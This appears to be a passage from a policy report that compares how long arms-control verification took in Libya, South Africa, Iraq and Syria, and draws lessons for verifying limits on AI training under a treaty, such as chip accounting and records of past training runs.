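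The IAEA called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings if the evidence supported it, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. The agency found Libya's explanation for the contamination "consistent", but much of Libya's account of the programme's early history only "not inconsistent". A verifier of AI training could similarly distinguish runs it had re-executed from runs for which it had only an explanation.

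On 12 September 2008, almost four years and nine months after the announcement, the agency declared that the issues it had reported to its board were no longer outstanding. It was still looking for the origin of some of the uranium and acknowledged that it could not fully reconstruct parts of the programme, but it had decided that these gaps no longer justified treating Libya as a special case.

More inspectors in Libya would not have made the Pakistani parts arrive sooner, so the wait for them counts as inherent delay. But the supplier countries could have shortened that wait, so an AI treaty should also require chip makers, cloud companies and their governments to answer a verifier's questions by a deadline.

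### The broader conclusion

Even after the IAEA settles the known questions about a country, it may not be confident that the country has nothing else to declare. That confidence requires the "broader conclusion", the agency's finding that all nuclear material in a country has remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the country diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. The country must also have a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Without the broader conclusion, the agency may still be able to vouch for the declared material, as it did for Iran in 2010.

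The interval between a country's protocol and the IAEA's broader conclusion is clearest for South Africa. The IAEA circulated the text of South Africa's protocol on 24 October 2002 and first drew the broader conclusion for 2010, about eight years later. Libya's protocol entered into force on 11 August 2006. The agency was still working towards the conclusion in September 2008, and Kelley reports that it had reached it by 2018, so Libya's interval was between two and twelve years.

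These intervals are a poor measure of how long the evidence took. South Africa had been under inspection for eleven years when the IAEA circulated the country's protocol, and the model text for such protocols was not published until 1997. So at least nine of the 17 years between the main findings of 1993 and the broader conclusion passed before South Africa met the legal conditions for that conclusion. It is unclear how much of the remaining eight years was spent on evidence. The agency stopped its special monitoring of former weapons equipment in 2004, and it drew the conclusion two years before it finished characterising the waste. This suggests it was not waiting for a perfect account.

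Ratification delayed inspectors in Libya little, if at all. The protocol took more than two and a half years to enter into force, but Libya had been following it since the end of 2003, and the IAEA had finished reviewing the first declarations under it by September 2004. An AI treaty could likewise have host countries open their sites to inspectors before their parliaments ratify it.

Annual reporting adds a smaller delay, because the IAEA draws its conclusions for a calendar year and publishes them the following year. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), for example, is dated 29 April 2020. If inspectors settled the last open question about a country in January 2019, its government might have had to wait about 15 months to read the result. The IAEA released its 1993 findings on South Africa much sooner after the inspections because it reported them separately and listed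 what was still open.

In 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for only 75 of the 137 countries with a protocol in force, including Morocco for the first time, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For nearly all the others, it could vouch only for the declared material. The lack of a broader conclusion is therefore not an accusation against a country. If governments made the end of sanctions or restrictions depend on an equivalent finding for AI, an honest host country could wait years for relief.

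Each conclusion covers a single year, and the agency needs new evidence to draw another. For 2019, it could not repeat the conclusion for one country that had previously received it.

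## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2004

In March 2003, American and British ministers cited South Africa to the UN Security Council as an example of how a country behaves when it really wants to disarm. Iraq had by then been under orders for twelve years to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and ended its nuclear programme after the Gulf War of 1991, so for much of those twelve years inspectors were trying to confirm disarmament that had already happened.

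Three sets of inspectors worked in Iraq under very different conditions. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), covered chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA covered the nuclear programme. The American-led Iraq Survey Group worked after the 2003 invasion.

| Period | Inspectors | Iraq's cooperation | Time on the ground | Result |
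|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1991–December 1998 | UNSCOM and IAEA | False declarations and refused access | 7 years and 7 months | Nuclear questions largely settled, the others not |
| November 2002–March 2003 | UNMOVIC and IAEA | Prompt access, few new documents | 3½ months | No evidence of active programmes, but the list of missing items no shorter |
| May 2003–September 2004 | Iraq Survey Group | Government overthrown, its leaders in custody | 16 months | No stockpiles found |

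### The deadlines of 1991

The first timetable, set by the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) on 3 April, gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Secretary-General had 45 days to draw up a plan, and Iraq was to hand over the weapons within 45 days of the Council approving it. This part of the work could have been finished that summer under the timetable, but UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, stayed until December 1998, according to Charles Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*. Duelfer was UNSCOM's deputy chairman and later directed the Iraq Survey Group's investigation.

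The timetable could work only if the first declaration was honest. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, four years after the declaration was due. It then admitted to producing 8,445 litres of anthrax and 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq*. It first said it had made only a few grams of the nerve agent VX, but eventually admitted to 3.9 tonnes. It also raised its declared number of R-400 bombs, which could carry chemical or biological agents, from 1,200 to 1,550.

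Each revision affected more than one figure. Any botulinum toxin left over from 1991 would probably have lost most of its strength, but inspectors still needed to know how much Iraq had made, because the same fermenters could produce anthrax. An error in the toxin total therefore changed the estimate of how much anthrax Iraq could have made.

Iraq also kept inspectors out of buildings. In 1997 the Security Council condemned Iraq for repeatedly refusing access, in a resolution reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. In March 1998 Iraq promised immediate and unrestricted access, but nine months later the inspectors withdrew. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days, and no inspector returned for almost four years.

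The nuclear inspections started badly but ended better. US Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the Security Council in 2003 that, in 1991, the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme. By December 1998, however, the agency considered all nuclear disarmament issues resolved. According to its work programme (IAEA, 2003), the agency had accounted for all the nuclear material that mattered and removed all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from Iraq. It still lacked documents on weapon design and centrifuges, but it judged that long-term monitoring could allow for these gaps.

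Both sets of inspectors faced the same government in the same years, so obstruction can't fully explain why only the nuclear accounts came close to balancing. The materials also differed in how easily they could be tracked. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it and fly it out of the country, whereas anthrax can be grown from a small seed stock and poured away.

### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

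In 1991 Iraq destroyed many of its weapons on its own, without inviting inspectors or giving them full records. This left inspectors with a simple sum that they could not complete:

remaining = produced − used − destroyed

They needed all three figures on the right and often had none that they could trust.

| Item | Iraq's declaration | What inspectors could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Imported Scud missiles | 819 | What had happened to 817 |
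| R-400 bombs | 1,550 produced | At least 300 to 350 unaccounted for |
| Artillery shells filled with mustard gas | 550 destroyed | No confirmation, and the gas would still be potent |
| VX | 3.9 tonnes, all used or destroyed | Traces at the destruction sites, but not the amount |
| Anthrax | 8,445 litres, with the stored stock destroyed in 1991 | Capacity to make 22,000 to 39,000 litres |

Inspectors could account for all but two of the missiles because missiles are large objects that had been bought and shipped. The anthrax was much harder to account for. Early in 2003 Iraq proposed using advanced technology to measure the anthrax it had dumped at one site. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 7 March, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), that the results would be open to interpretation. Even proof that Iraq had destroyed all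 8,445 litres would not have settled how much it had produced, because estimates of its production capacity allowed for another 13,555 to 30,555 litres. UNMOVIC worked with a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived, which appears to have been wrong.

Excavation was also slow. Iraq reopened a disposal site that had earlier been considered too dangerous to investigate fully, and by 7 March it had found eight complete bombs and many fragments. Blix said this would at best show how many bombs had been destroyed there, and someone would still have to establish how many had ever existed. Laboratories identified anthrax DNA in liquid from two R-400 bombs excavated that year. UNMOVIC (2003) reported on the strain late in the year, months after the inspectors had left.

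Iraq also supplied the names of many people who had taken part in the destruction. Blix reasoned that a government with such a detailed list must also have records of the quantities destroyed. This was a fair inference, but Duelfer later found that Saddam Hussein's regime had made many major decisions without writing them down.

The delay could have been avoided if inspectors had watched the destruction in 1991 and counted the weapons. Twelve years later, a larger team could have dug faster and interviewed more people, but the delay was almost impossible to remove because the team could not have recovered numbers that nobody had recorded.

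The same could happen with AI. Suppose a host scraps 5,000 chips before an agreement takes effect and keeps no serial numbers. Inspectors may find crushed electronics but be unable to tell how many chips were destroyed. If the chips were hidden instead, they could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about six days. Deleting a checkpoint leaves no physical remains, and there may be a copy. A host that expects punishment for earlier training runs has a motive to delete the evidence before it signs, so negotiators should offer some protection for past conduct in exchange for preserved records.

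### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity and demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Inspections resumed on 27 November. They continued until 17 March 2003, and the inspectors left the next day, according to Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003). The war began on 19 March.

In those 111 days, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, 27 of them new, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Together, the two agencies averaged almost nine inspections a day. Inspectors could arrive anywhere without notice, and American and French aircraft photographed sites for them. Blix reported far fewer difficulties over access than UNSCOM had faced.

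UNMOVIC's inspectors made quick progress where there was something to destroy. Iraq had declared its Al Samoud 2 missile and argued that it was legal, but an international panel of experts calculated that its range was longer than allowed. Iraq accepted the order to destroy it, and by the time the inspectors left, they had supervised the destruction of 72 of the 76 missiles and 47 of the 118 warheads.

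UNMOVIC made little progress on the old questions. It had sorted them into 29 groups, each ending with a list of what Iraq could do to help, according to UN News' *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament*. For the R-400 bombs, it wanted Iraq to provide any remaining bombs, the moulds, production documents, an explanation of the markings and evidence that production had stopped after September 1990. It later selected twelve key tasks from the 29 groups. In June, Blix said that neither inspections nor Iraqi explanations had shortened the long list of missing items, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). He added that it was wrong to conclude that something exists merely because it is unaccounted for.

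Interviews could have replaced some of the missing documents, but most of the people UNMOVIC asked refused its terms. It requested 54 private interviews and held 14. By 7 March ten people had accepted, seven of them in the preceding week. British Foreign Secretary Jack Straw compared this with an UNSCOM list of 3,500 people who had worked on the weapons programmes, and said the regime had threatened those who did talk. Even at seven interviews a week, the random sample of 299 used earlier in this report would take about ten months.

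### How much more time the inspectors wanted

On 7 March, Blix estimated before the Council that the remaining tasks "would not take years, nor weeks, but months", assuming an active Iraqi effort and continued outside pressure. Inspectors would have to verify sites and items, analyse documents, interview people with relevant knowledge and draw conclusions. Shortly before, he had told the German weekly *Die Zeit* that his team would need a few months even if Iraq cooperated immediately and unconditionally, according to The Irish Times' *Weapons inspections could take months says Blix*.

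Blix assumed full cooperation, so his estimate of months was nearly an estimate of inherent delay. He wanted somewhat more staff to check road traffic and underground sites, but said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. He also expected monitoring to continue after the tasks were finished, so his estimate covered the time needed to reach a finding on past weapons, not the time until inspections ended.

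The inspectors needed part of their first three and a half months to learn what to ask. Blix presented the draft work programme, which contained the list of tasks, on 19 March. He said it would have been difficult to write without the knowledge gained since November, according to a copy of his remarks published by the Acronym Institute.

On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said he expected to provide a thorough assessment of the nuclear question "in the near future". Twelve days later, the agency estimated in its work programme that this would take a few months, barring exceptional circumstances, and gave Iraq two to three months to supply the necessary documents, names and explanations.

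ElBaradei had good reason to expect a quick result. Because the IAEA had settled the earlier history by 1998, it only had to find out whether Iraq had revived the programme during the inspectors' absence. It had also already investigated several specific suspicions, including two for which inspectors had documents to examine, unlike with the anthrax. One was that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to import were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets and produced designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. After comparing these with interviews, the agency concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges. The agency also examined documents about a sale of uranium from Niger, and established that they were not authentic by comparing their form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government.

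Powell still disputed the finding on the tubes. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003), he said a European country had reported specifications too exact for ordinary rockets. The IAEA kept the matter open. It also acknowledged that no inspection could guarantee the absence of small activities, such as simulations on personal computers or laboratory work by a few scientists.

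### The objection that time would not help

Powell told the Council that the issue was whether Iraq had decided to disarm, not how many inspectors there were or how much time they had. If it had, he said, it would reveal its mobile laboratories and underground sites, and nobody would need to search for them. He thought more time would let Iraq shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors and wait for governments to lose interest, as he believed it had done in 1998.

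Straw gave an example that required no searching. In October 1991 the Council had ordered Iraq to outlaw work on weapons of mass destruction. Twelve years later, Iraq had issued a decree that covered private individuals and mixed companies but not the state. Straw agreed that inspectors could not complete their verification within days. He wanted Iraq to comply at once, and the revised draft resolution from Britain, the United States and Spain gave it ten days, until 17 March, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*.

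Spain's foreign minister, Ana Palacio, argued more narrowly that inspectors might get results on nuclear material and missiles without Iraq's willing help, but not on chemical and biological weapons. Her view fits the record quite well.

France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue. France proposed that the inspectors rank the remaining tasks, report every three weeks and work to a timetable shorter than the 120 days in an earlier resolution. After the order to withdraw, Blix said he did not think it reasonable "to close the door to inspections after three and a half months". According to UN News' *Probe for Iraqi weapons should have continued*, he also doubted that the Council had foreseen such a short period when it adopted the resolution in November.

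Powell and Straw were right that Iraq could have done much more and that it caused some of the delay. Straw said that "the truth takes only seconds to tell," but their argument depended on the weapons still existing. Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its stocks was substantially true, but Iraq could not prove it, and it is hard to tell whether a government has nothing left to hand over or is refusing to cooperate.

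How certain a government should have been of hidden stocks after the inspections depended on how certain it was before them. Suppose three and a half months of visits had a 50% chance of finding hidden stocks if there were any. By the formula used earlier for undeclared data centres, a government that began 90% certain should still have been 82% certain after the visits found none, and one that began 50% certain should have dropped to 33%. The same result could therefore leave the first government ready for war and the second asking for more inspections.

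The pressure on Iraq also limited the time available for inspections. Blix thought that strong outside pressure might well explain the better access, and Straw attributed it to the more than 200,000 American and British troops in the region. Governments can't easily keep a force of that size in place while laboratories analyse soil samples. French foreign minister Dominique de Villepin insisted that the military agenda must not dictate the calendar of inspections, but it did, and the UN withdrew its staff after Washington and London sent information about the staff's safety. The Council never decided on the work programme, as Blix noted in April in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003), so nobody tested his estimate.

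Governments could press a host to accept AI inspections by threatening to cut off chips or impose sanctions, which would cost less to maintain than an army. But as in Iraq, if the host cooperates only under pressure, the verifier has to finish before those governments lose patience.

### The search under occupation

After the invasion, a military unit searched suspected sites and found no weapons stocks. In May 2003 the United States replaced this effort with the Iraq Survey Group, which included British and Australian staff. Duelfer says the group had about 1,600 people, including support staff, while Salon (2004) counted 1,200 inspectors.

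The group had access that no UN inspector had ever had. It could enter any site it could reach safely. It seized thousands of boxes of documents, and hundreds of linguists worked through them at a large facility in Qatar. Many senior officials were in detention near its headquarters. After soldiers captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December 2003, one FBI agent spoke with him for several hours a day over several months. The group had the oil ministry's complete records, which helped it work out what the regime had spent its money on.

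The Iraq Survey Group began with a list of more than 500 suspected sites. When it found no weapons there, it turned to interviews and documents. David Kay, the group's first head, concluded that there was no stockpile and left Iraq in early December 2003, about seven months after the group's creation. Charles Duelfer took over in January and also investigated why the regime had kept or destroyed its weapons at different times. The group's report followed on 30 September 2004.

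Duelfer told the US Senate in October that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and eliminated its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The Iraq Inquiry noted that the report left open a small possibility that some weapons remained. The group planned to keep following up new reports. Saddam's officials were convinced that he would restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but the group found no written plan and had to rely on his remarks and his aides' understanding of what he wanted. Duelfer added material to the report in March 2005.

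The war and its aftermath accounted for much of the sixteen months. Looters had emptied many sites before the teams arrived. Iraqis' tips about hidden weapons were often attempts to get a reward, and some of the most interesting documents were forgeries. Scientists who had been willing to talk began to avoid the Iraq Survey Group after American officials suggested they might face trial, and later because they feared the insurgents. Analysts often left just as they began to know their subject, and some kept testing pre-war assessments when they should have been finding out what was there. The group reported that an explosion during a mission in April 2004 killed two soldiers.

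These conditions make the sixteen months a poor measure of how long UNMOVIC would have needed. Looting and violence slowed the search, and it took longer because it also covered Saddam's motives, whereas Blix had promised only to resolve the key disarmament tasks. But UNMOVIC could not have questioned Saddam in custody, and its witnesses would still have had reason to fear him.

Kay's seven months are the better comparison, and they suggest that Blix's estimate of "months" was realistic for the question governments cared about most, whether Iraq still had large stocks. ElBaradei's estimate looks even more realistic, because the IAEA had fewer questions left and the later search supported its findings. But seven years of UNSCOM inspections and sixteen months of almost unlimited access did not produce a complete account of the anthrax, so a few more months for UNMOVIC probably wouldn't have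 either. Blix could have met his estimate only if the Security Council had been willing to close some of the twelve tasks despite gaps in the evidence, as the IAEA's board later did for Libya.

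## Chemical weapons inspections in Syria since 2013

Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons during a civil war, and inspectors had checked nearly all the declared sites within seven weeks of the first agreement. Thirteen years later, they still can't say whether the declaration was complete. Both tasks came from the mandate that the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the UN Security Council adopted on 27 September 2013. Since rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government has been helping with questions that his government had evaded, which gives some idea of how much time cooperation saves.

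### The declared weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated a framework with Russia, Syria's ally. It gave Syria a week to list its weapons, until November to disable its production equipment, and until mid-2014 to eliminate all its chemical weapons and equipment.

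| Date | Event | Days after the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2013 | The United States and Russia agree on the framework; Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention | 0 |
| By 21 September | Syria submits a first list of weapons and sites | 7 |
| 1 October | The first inspectors arrive in Damascus | 17 |
| By 24 October | Syria submits its formal declaration | 40 |
| 31 October | The OPCW announces that Syria has disabled all declared equipment for making chemical weapons and filling munitions | 47 |
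| 7 January 2014 | The first declared chemicals leave Syria by ship | 115 |
| 23 June 2014 | The last declared chemicals leave | 282 |

Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025). It also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Inspectors visited 21 of the 23 sites in October. The other two were too dangerous to reach, but Syria said it had moved their equipment to sites that inspectors could visit. Syrian staff later filmed one of the two with a sealed camera that recorded its own location.

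Inspectors could work this fast because Syria told them where to go and what they would find there. They compared vats, filling machines and containers with a list, then watched Syrian workers destroy the equipment with cutting torches and heavy vehicles. They did not have to work out what a machine had produced in earlier years. The threat of air strikes also gave the government a reason to keep to the timetable.

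The chemicals took almost eight months longer than the equipment, mainly because of transport. Trucks had to carry them to the port of Latakia on roads near the fighting, and Syria missed deadlines on 31 December and 5 February. Syria blamed the security situation, while Western governments accused it of stalling. Either way, most of the 282 days are little help in estimating how long it takes to verify a declared stock.

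None of these checks showed whether the list was complete, and the OPCW's confirmation covered only what Syria had declared, as Al-Bab points out.

### Ten years of questions about the rest

In 2014 the OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team to find out what was missing from Syria's declaration. The team compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and asked Syrian officials about anything that did not match. Syria then offered an explanation or amended its declaration. By February 2021 the two sides had held 24 rounds of consultations.

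An amendment to Syria's declaration could answer one question but raise several more. If Syria admitted to another laboratory, inspectors had to ask what it had made, how much and where the product had gone. Samples also raised new questions. In September 2020, inspectors took some from large containers at a declared site, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent that Syria had not declared. The team added this to its list of open issues the following year. By September 2021, Syria had amended its declaration 17 times and 20 issues remained, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

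In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still had and resolve every open issue. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. That summer Syria reported that Israeli missiles had hit an underground site involved in one of the open issues, and the OPCW followed up with three letters.

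*Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW's monthly report of 24 May, counts 26 issues since 2014, of which the OPCW and Syria have resolved seven. The other 19 were still open when Assad fell. Seven issues in almost eleven years is about one every 18 months, and at that pace the remaining 19 would have taken another 29 years. They might have taken longer, since the easier issues were probably resolved first.

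### Access after December 2024

The change of government removed the most obvious obstacle to inspections. In early 2025 the head of the OPCW met Syria's new leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, in Damascus. A first team visited five sites, some of them looted or bombed, from 12 to 21 March, according to Levant News' *Damascus Reveals Secret Chemical Weapons Sites of Previous Regime* (2025), relaying Reuters. After a second visit in April, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reported that the authorities had provided visas, security escorts and full access to sites and personnel (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025).

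| Date | Event | Months since Assad's fall |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The first inspection team visits five sites | 3 |
| August 2025 | Inspectors take samples from buried barrels | 8 |
| November 2025 | The OPCW establishes a continuous presence in Syria | 11 |
| 17 March 2026 | Inspectors leave because of the regional war | 15 |
| May 2026 | Inspectors return and find undeclared bombs and rockets | 17 |
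| June 2026 | Syria amends its declaration | 18 |
| August 2026 | The OPCW verifies the destruction of 42 bombs | 20 |

Better access quickly enlarged the OPCW's task. Besides the 26 declared locations, it now had information on more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme. By early January 2026, its teams had visited 19 locations, four of them already declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). The teams had therefore visited 15 suspected sites in about ten months. At that pace, visiting the other 85 would take nearly five years if there are exactly 100.

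By late May the teams had visited more than 20 locations, and the OPCW thought that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. That share is not a reliable guide to the rest of the list, because inspectors may have gone first to the sites they suspected most or to those they could reach safely.

The most important find was dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, which inspectors discovered at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Syria's representative to the OPCW put the number of munitions at more than 70.

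Verification again moved quickly once Syria had declared the finds. In June, Syria added a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites to its declaration. On 9 July the OPCW's Executive Council approved the arrangements for checking the storage sites and the destruction of unfilled munitions, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), inspectors confirmed in August that the stocks they examined matched the declaration and that workers had irreversibly destroyed 42 bombs. This was about three months after the discovery, though the bombs had been missing from the declaration for more than twelve years.

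By late May 2026, 17 months of cooperation had not resolved any of the remaining old issues. Of the original 26, 19 were still open, and Syria had not completed any of the measures it was supposed to complete within 90 days in 2020. Defence24 also reports 19 open issues after the August destruction. In March the OPCW (2026) reported that it had begun to reassess the whole programme, with a full inventory of sites, equipment and munitions. This is a sensible response to so many new leads, but it probably delays answers to individual questions.

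Syria's new officials can let inspectors into a building but may not know what their predecessors did there, because the old programme was secret. Most of what they can offer is access to documents and former experts. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. His government has an interest in lowering expectations, but the evidence so far supports him.

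The cause of the first ten years of delay is disputed. Russia told the Security Council in September that the OPCW's staff had dragged the process out for political reasons, and that the issues could have been resolved much earlier. The finds of May 2026 are strong evidence against this, because they show that Syria's declaration had left out weapons. Some of the open issues may still turn out to be bookkeeping errors rather than hidden weapons.

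The member states allowed Syria to regain its rights before all the questions were answered. Under their 2021 decision, it had to complete all the measures first. In November 2025 they let the Executive Council take progress into account instead, and in July 2026 the Council restored the rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). A host may lose interest once it has its reward, as Kelley thought Libya had. Syria had not lost interest by late November, when it told the OPCW's annual conference that it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Earlier that month, a team had also identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026)).

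### Delays from war, money and equipment

Inspectors visited 21 sites in October 2013. Under a much more helpful government, they later needed about ten months to visit 19. These visits took longer partly because finding out what happened at a site is harder than checking it against a list, but much of the difference comes from conditions unrelated to verification.

Security has been the clearest cause of delay. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the OPCW's staff left Syria on 17 March and began their next inspections in early May, about six weeks later. A separate group investigating past chemical attacks had planned interviews and site visits between late February and April but had to postpone them to June. Syria says that Israeli attacks also forced visits to be cancelled at other times. Some sites are mined, and the UN warned in January that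 several high-priority locations near Latakia were in dangerous areas (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*).

This delay is hard to classify as either inherent or procedural, because neither the host nor the verifier could have avoided it, but the same inspections would not have faced it in a country at peace.

Money seems to be a smaller problem for the inspectors than for Syria. The United States told the Security Council in September that the OPCW's trust fund covered the expected costs of its Syrian missions for 2026 and 2027. But Syria's own teams need equipment to enter sites safely, trained specialists, and ways to store and transport what they find. The OPCW sent its member states a list of these needs in November 2025, and more than six months later it was still waiting for Syria's written comments. Donors could shorten these procedural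 delays.

The number of sites also causes mostly procedural delay. Five teams working at the earlier pace could visit the remaining 85 suspected sites in less than a year, if each had its own escorts and mine-clearing experts. A long list does more harm if nobody guards the sites before inspectors arrive. In January 2026, the OPCW learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area that Syria had already reported to it. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Inspectors who arrive late may therefore have to find out where the evidence went before they can examine it.

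### Delays from samples and missing evidence

The barrels from August 2025 show how long laboratory work can take. They had lain under soil for an unknown time and were in poor condition.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors take the first samples | August 2025 | – |
| The OPCW gives Syria the results, which show a warfare agent and a product of its decay | 8 January 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
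| Inspectors take four more samples | 11 January 2026 | 3 days |
| The OPCW gives Syria the results, which show a second warfare agent | 11 May 2026 | 4 months |

Two rounds of sampling took about nine months. The chemistry can go much faster. According to The Trench's *Chemical weapon disarmament in Syria*, the UN's report on the Ghouta attack is dated 16 September 2013, which was only 26 days after the attack. By then investigators had collected samples, sent them to laboratories in Europe and written up the results. They had a simpler question, mainly whether somebody had used sarin, and governments were waiting for the answer. Still, two rounds at that speed would have taken less than two months. Most of the nine months therefore looks procedural, though public reports don't show how much of the time went on shipping, analysis or approval.

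More laboratories could shorten each round of sampling and analysis, but the rounds must still happen in sequence when one result determines what to look for next. Inspectors collected the second samples three days after the OPCW had shared the first results, and those samples revealed an agent that the first had not.

Documents are easier to divide among people. Syria handed over 34 boxes on 15 January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, on 4 March. At 200 pages a day, one analyst would need 500 working days to read Syria's total of 100,000 pages, and ten analysts would need 50. Comparing the documents with one another and with interviews takes longer, particularly if a document mentions someone inspectors then have to find.

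After Assad's fall, Israel bombed what its foreign minister called "residual chemical weapons capabilities" to keep them from radicals. The strikes may have prevented something worse, but they also destroyed evidence. Inspectors faced the same difficulty in Iraq, which secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991. The OPCW will eventually have to decide how much of the resulting uncertainty to accept.

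In November, Syria asked for a joint roadmap and timetable to complete inspection and destruction, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. A timetable would be useful for the visits, the laboratory work and the destruction of known munitions, but it could not include a reliable date for concluding that nothing else exists unless the parties first agreed how thorough a search would be enough.

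### Differences from AI training

Deleted training records leave no trace comparable to the chemical residues in the barrels. A new government that wanted to reveal its predecessor's forbidden training might have only the staff's memories and whatever files they had kept. The Syrian timeline is therefore too optimistic a guide to how long it would take to verify past AI violations.

The Syrian case is probably too pessimistic a guide to large data centres that are still in use. Seventy bombs and rockets fit into a storeroom and need neither electricity nor a large staff. A site with 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts, by the estimate used earlier, and its owner would need spare parts. The Syrian munitions are more like 1,000 chips in 14 racks, switched off and stored in a warehouse. Inspectors could easily overlook those for years, but the chips would do no training until somebody connected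 them to power.

A verifier of AI limits could also compare chip sales with inventories. Inspectors in Syria had no equally good check, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses and come from many suppliers. For smuggled chips, however, the verifier would again have to rely on incomplete documents and former participants.

Repeated rounds of questions should take less time in inspections of AI training than they did in Syria. Inspectors do not have to send a sample abroad if a trusted cluster is already near the data centre, and re-running a short segment of training takes minutes or hours. They could ask the host about a mismatch the next morning, while the OPCW had to wait four months. The host might still take weeks to answer, especially if the engineers who ran the training had left.
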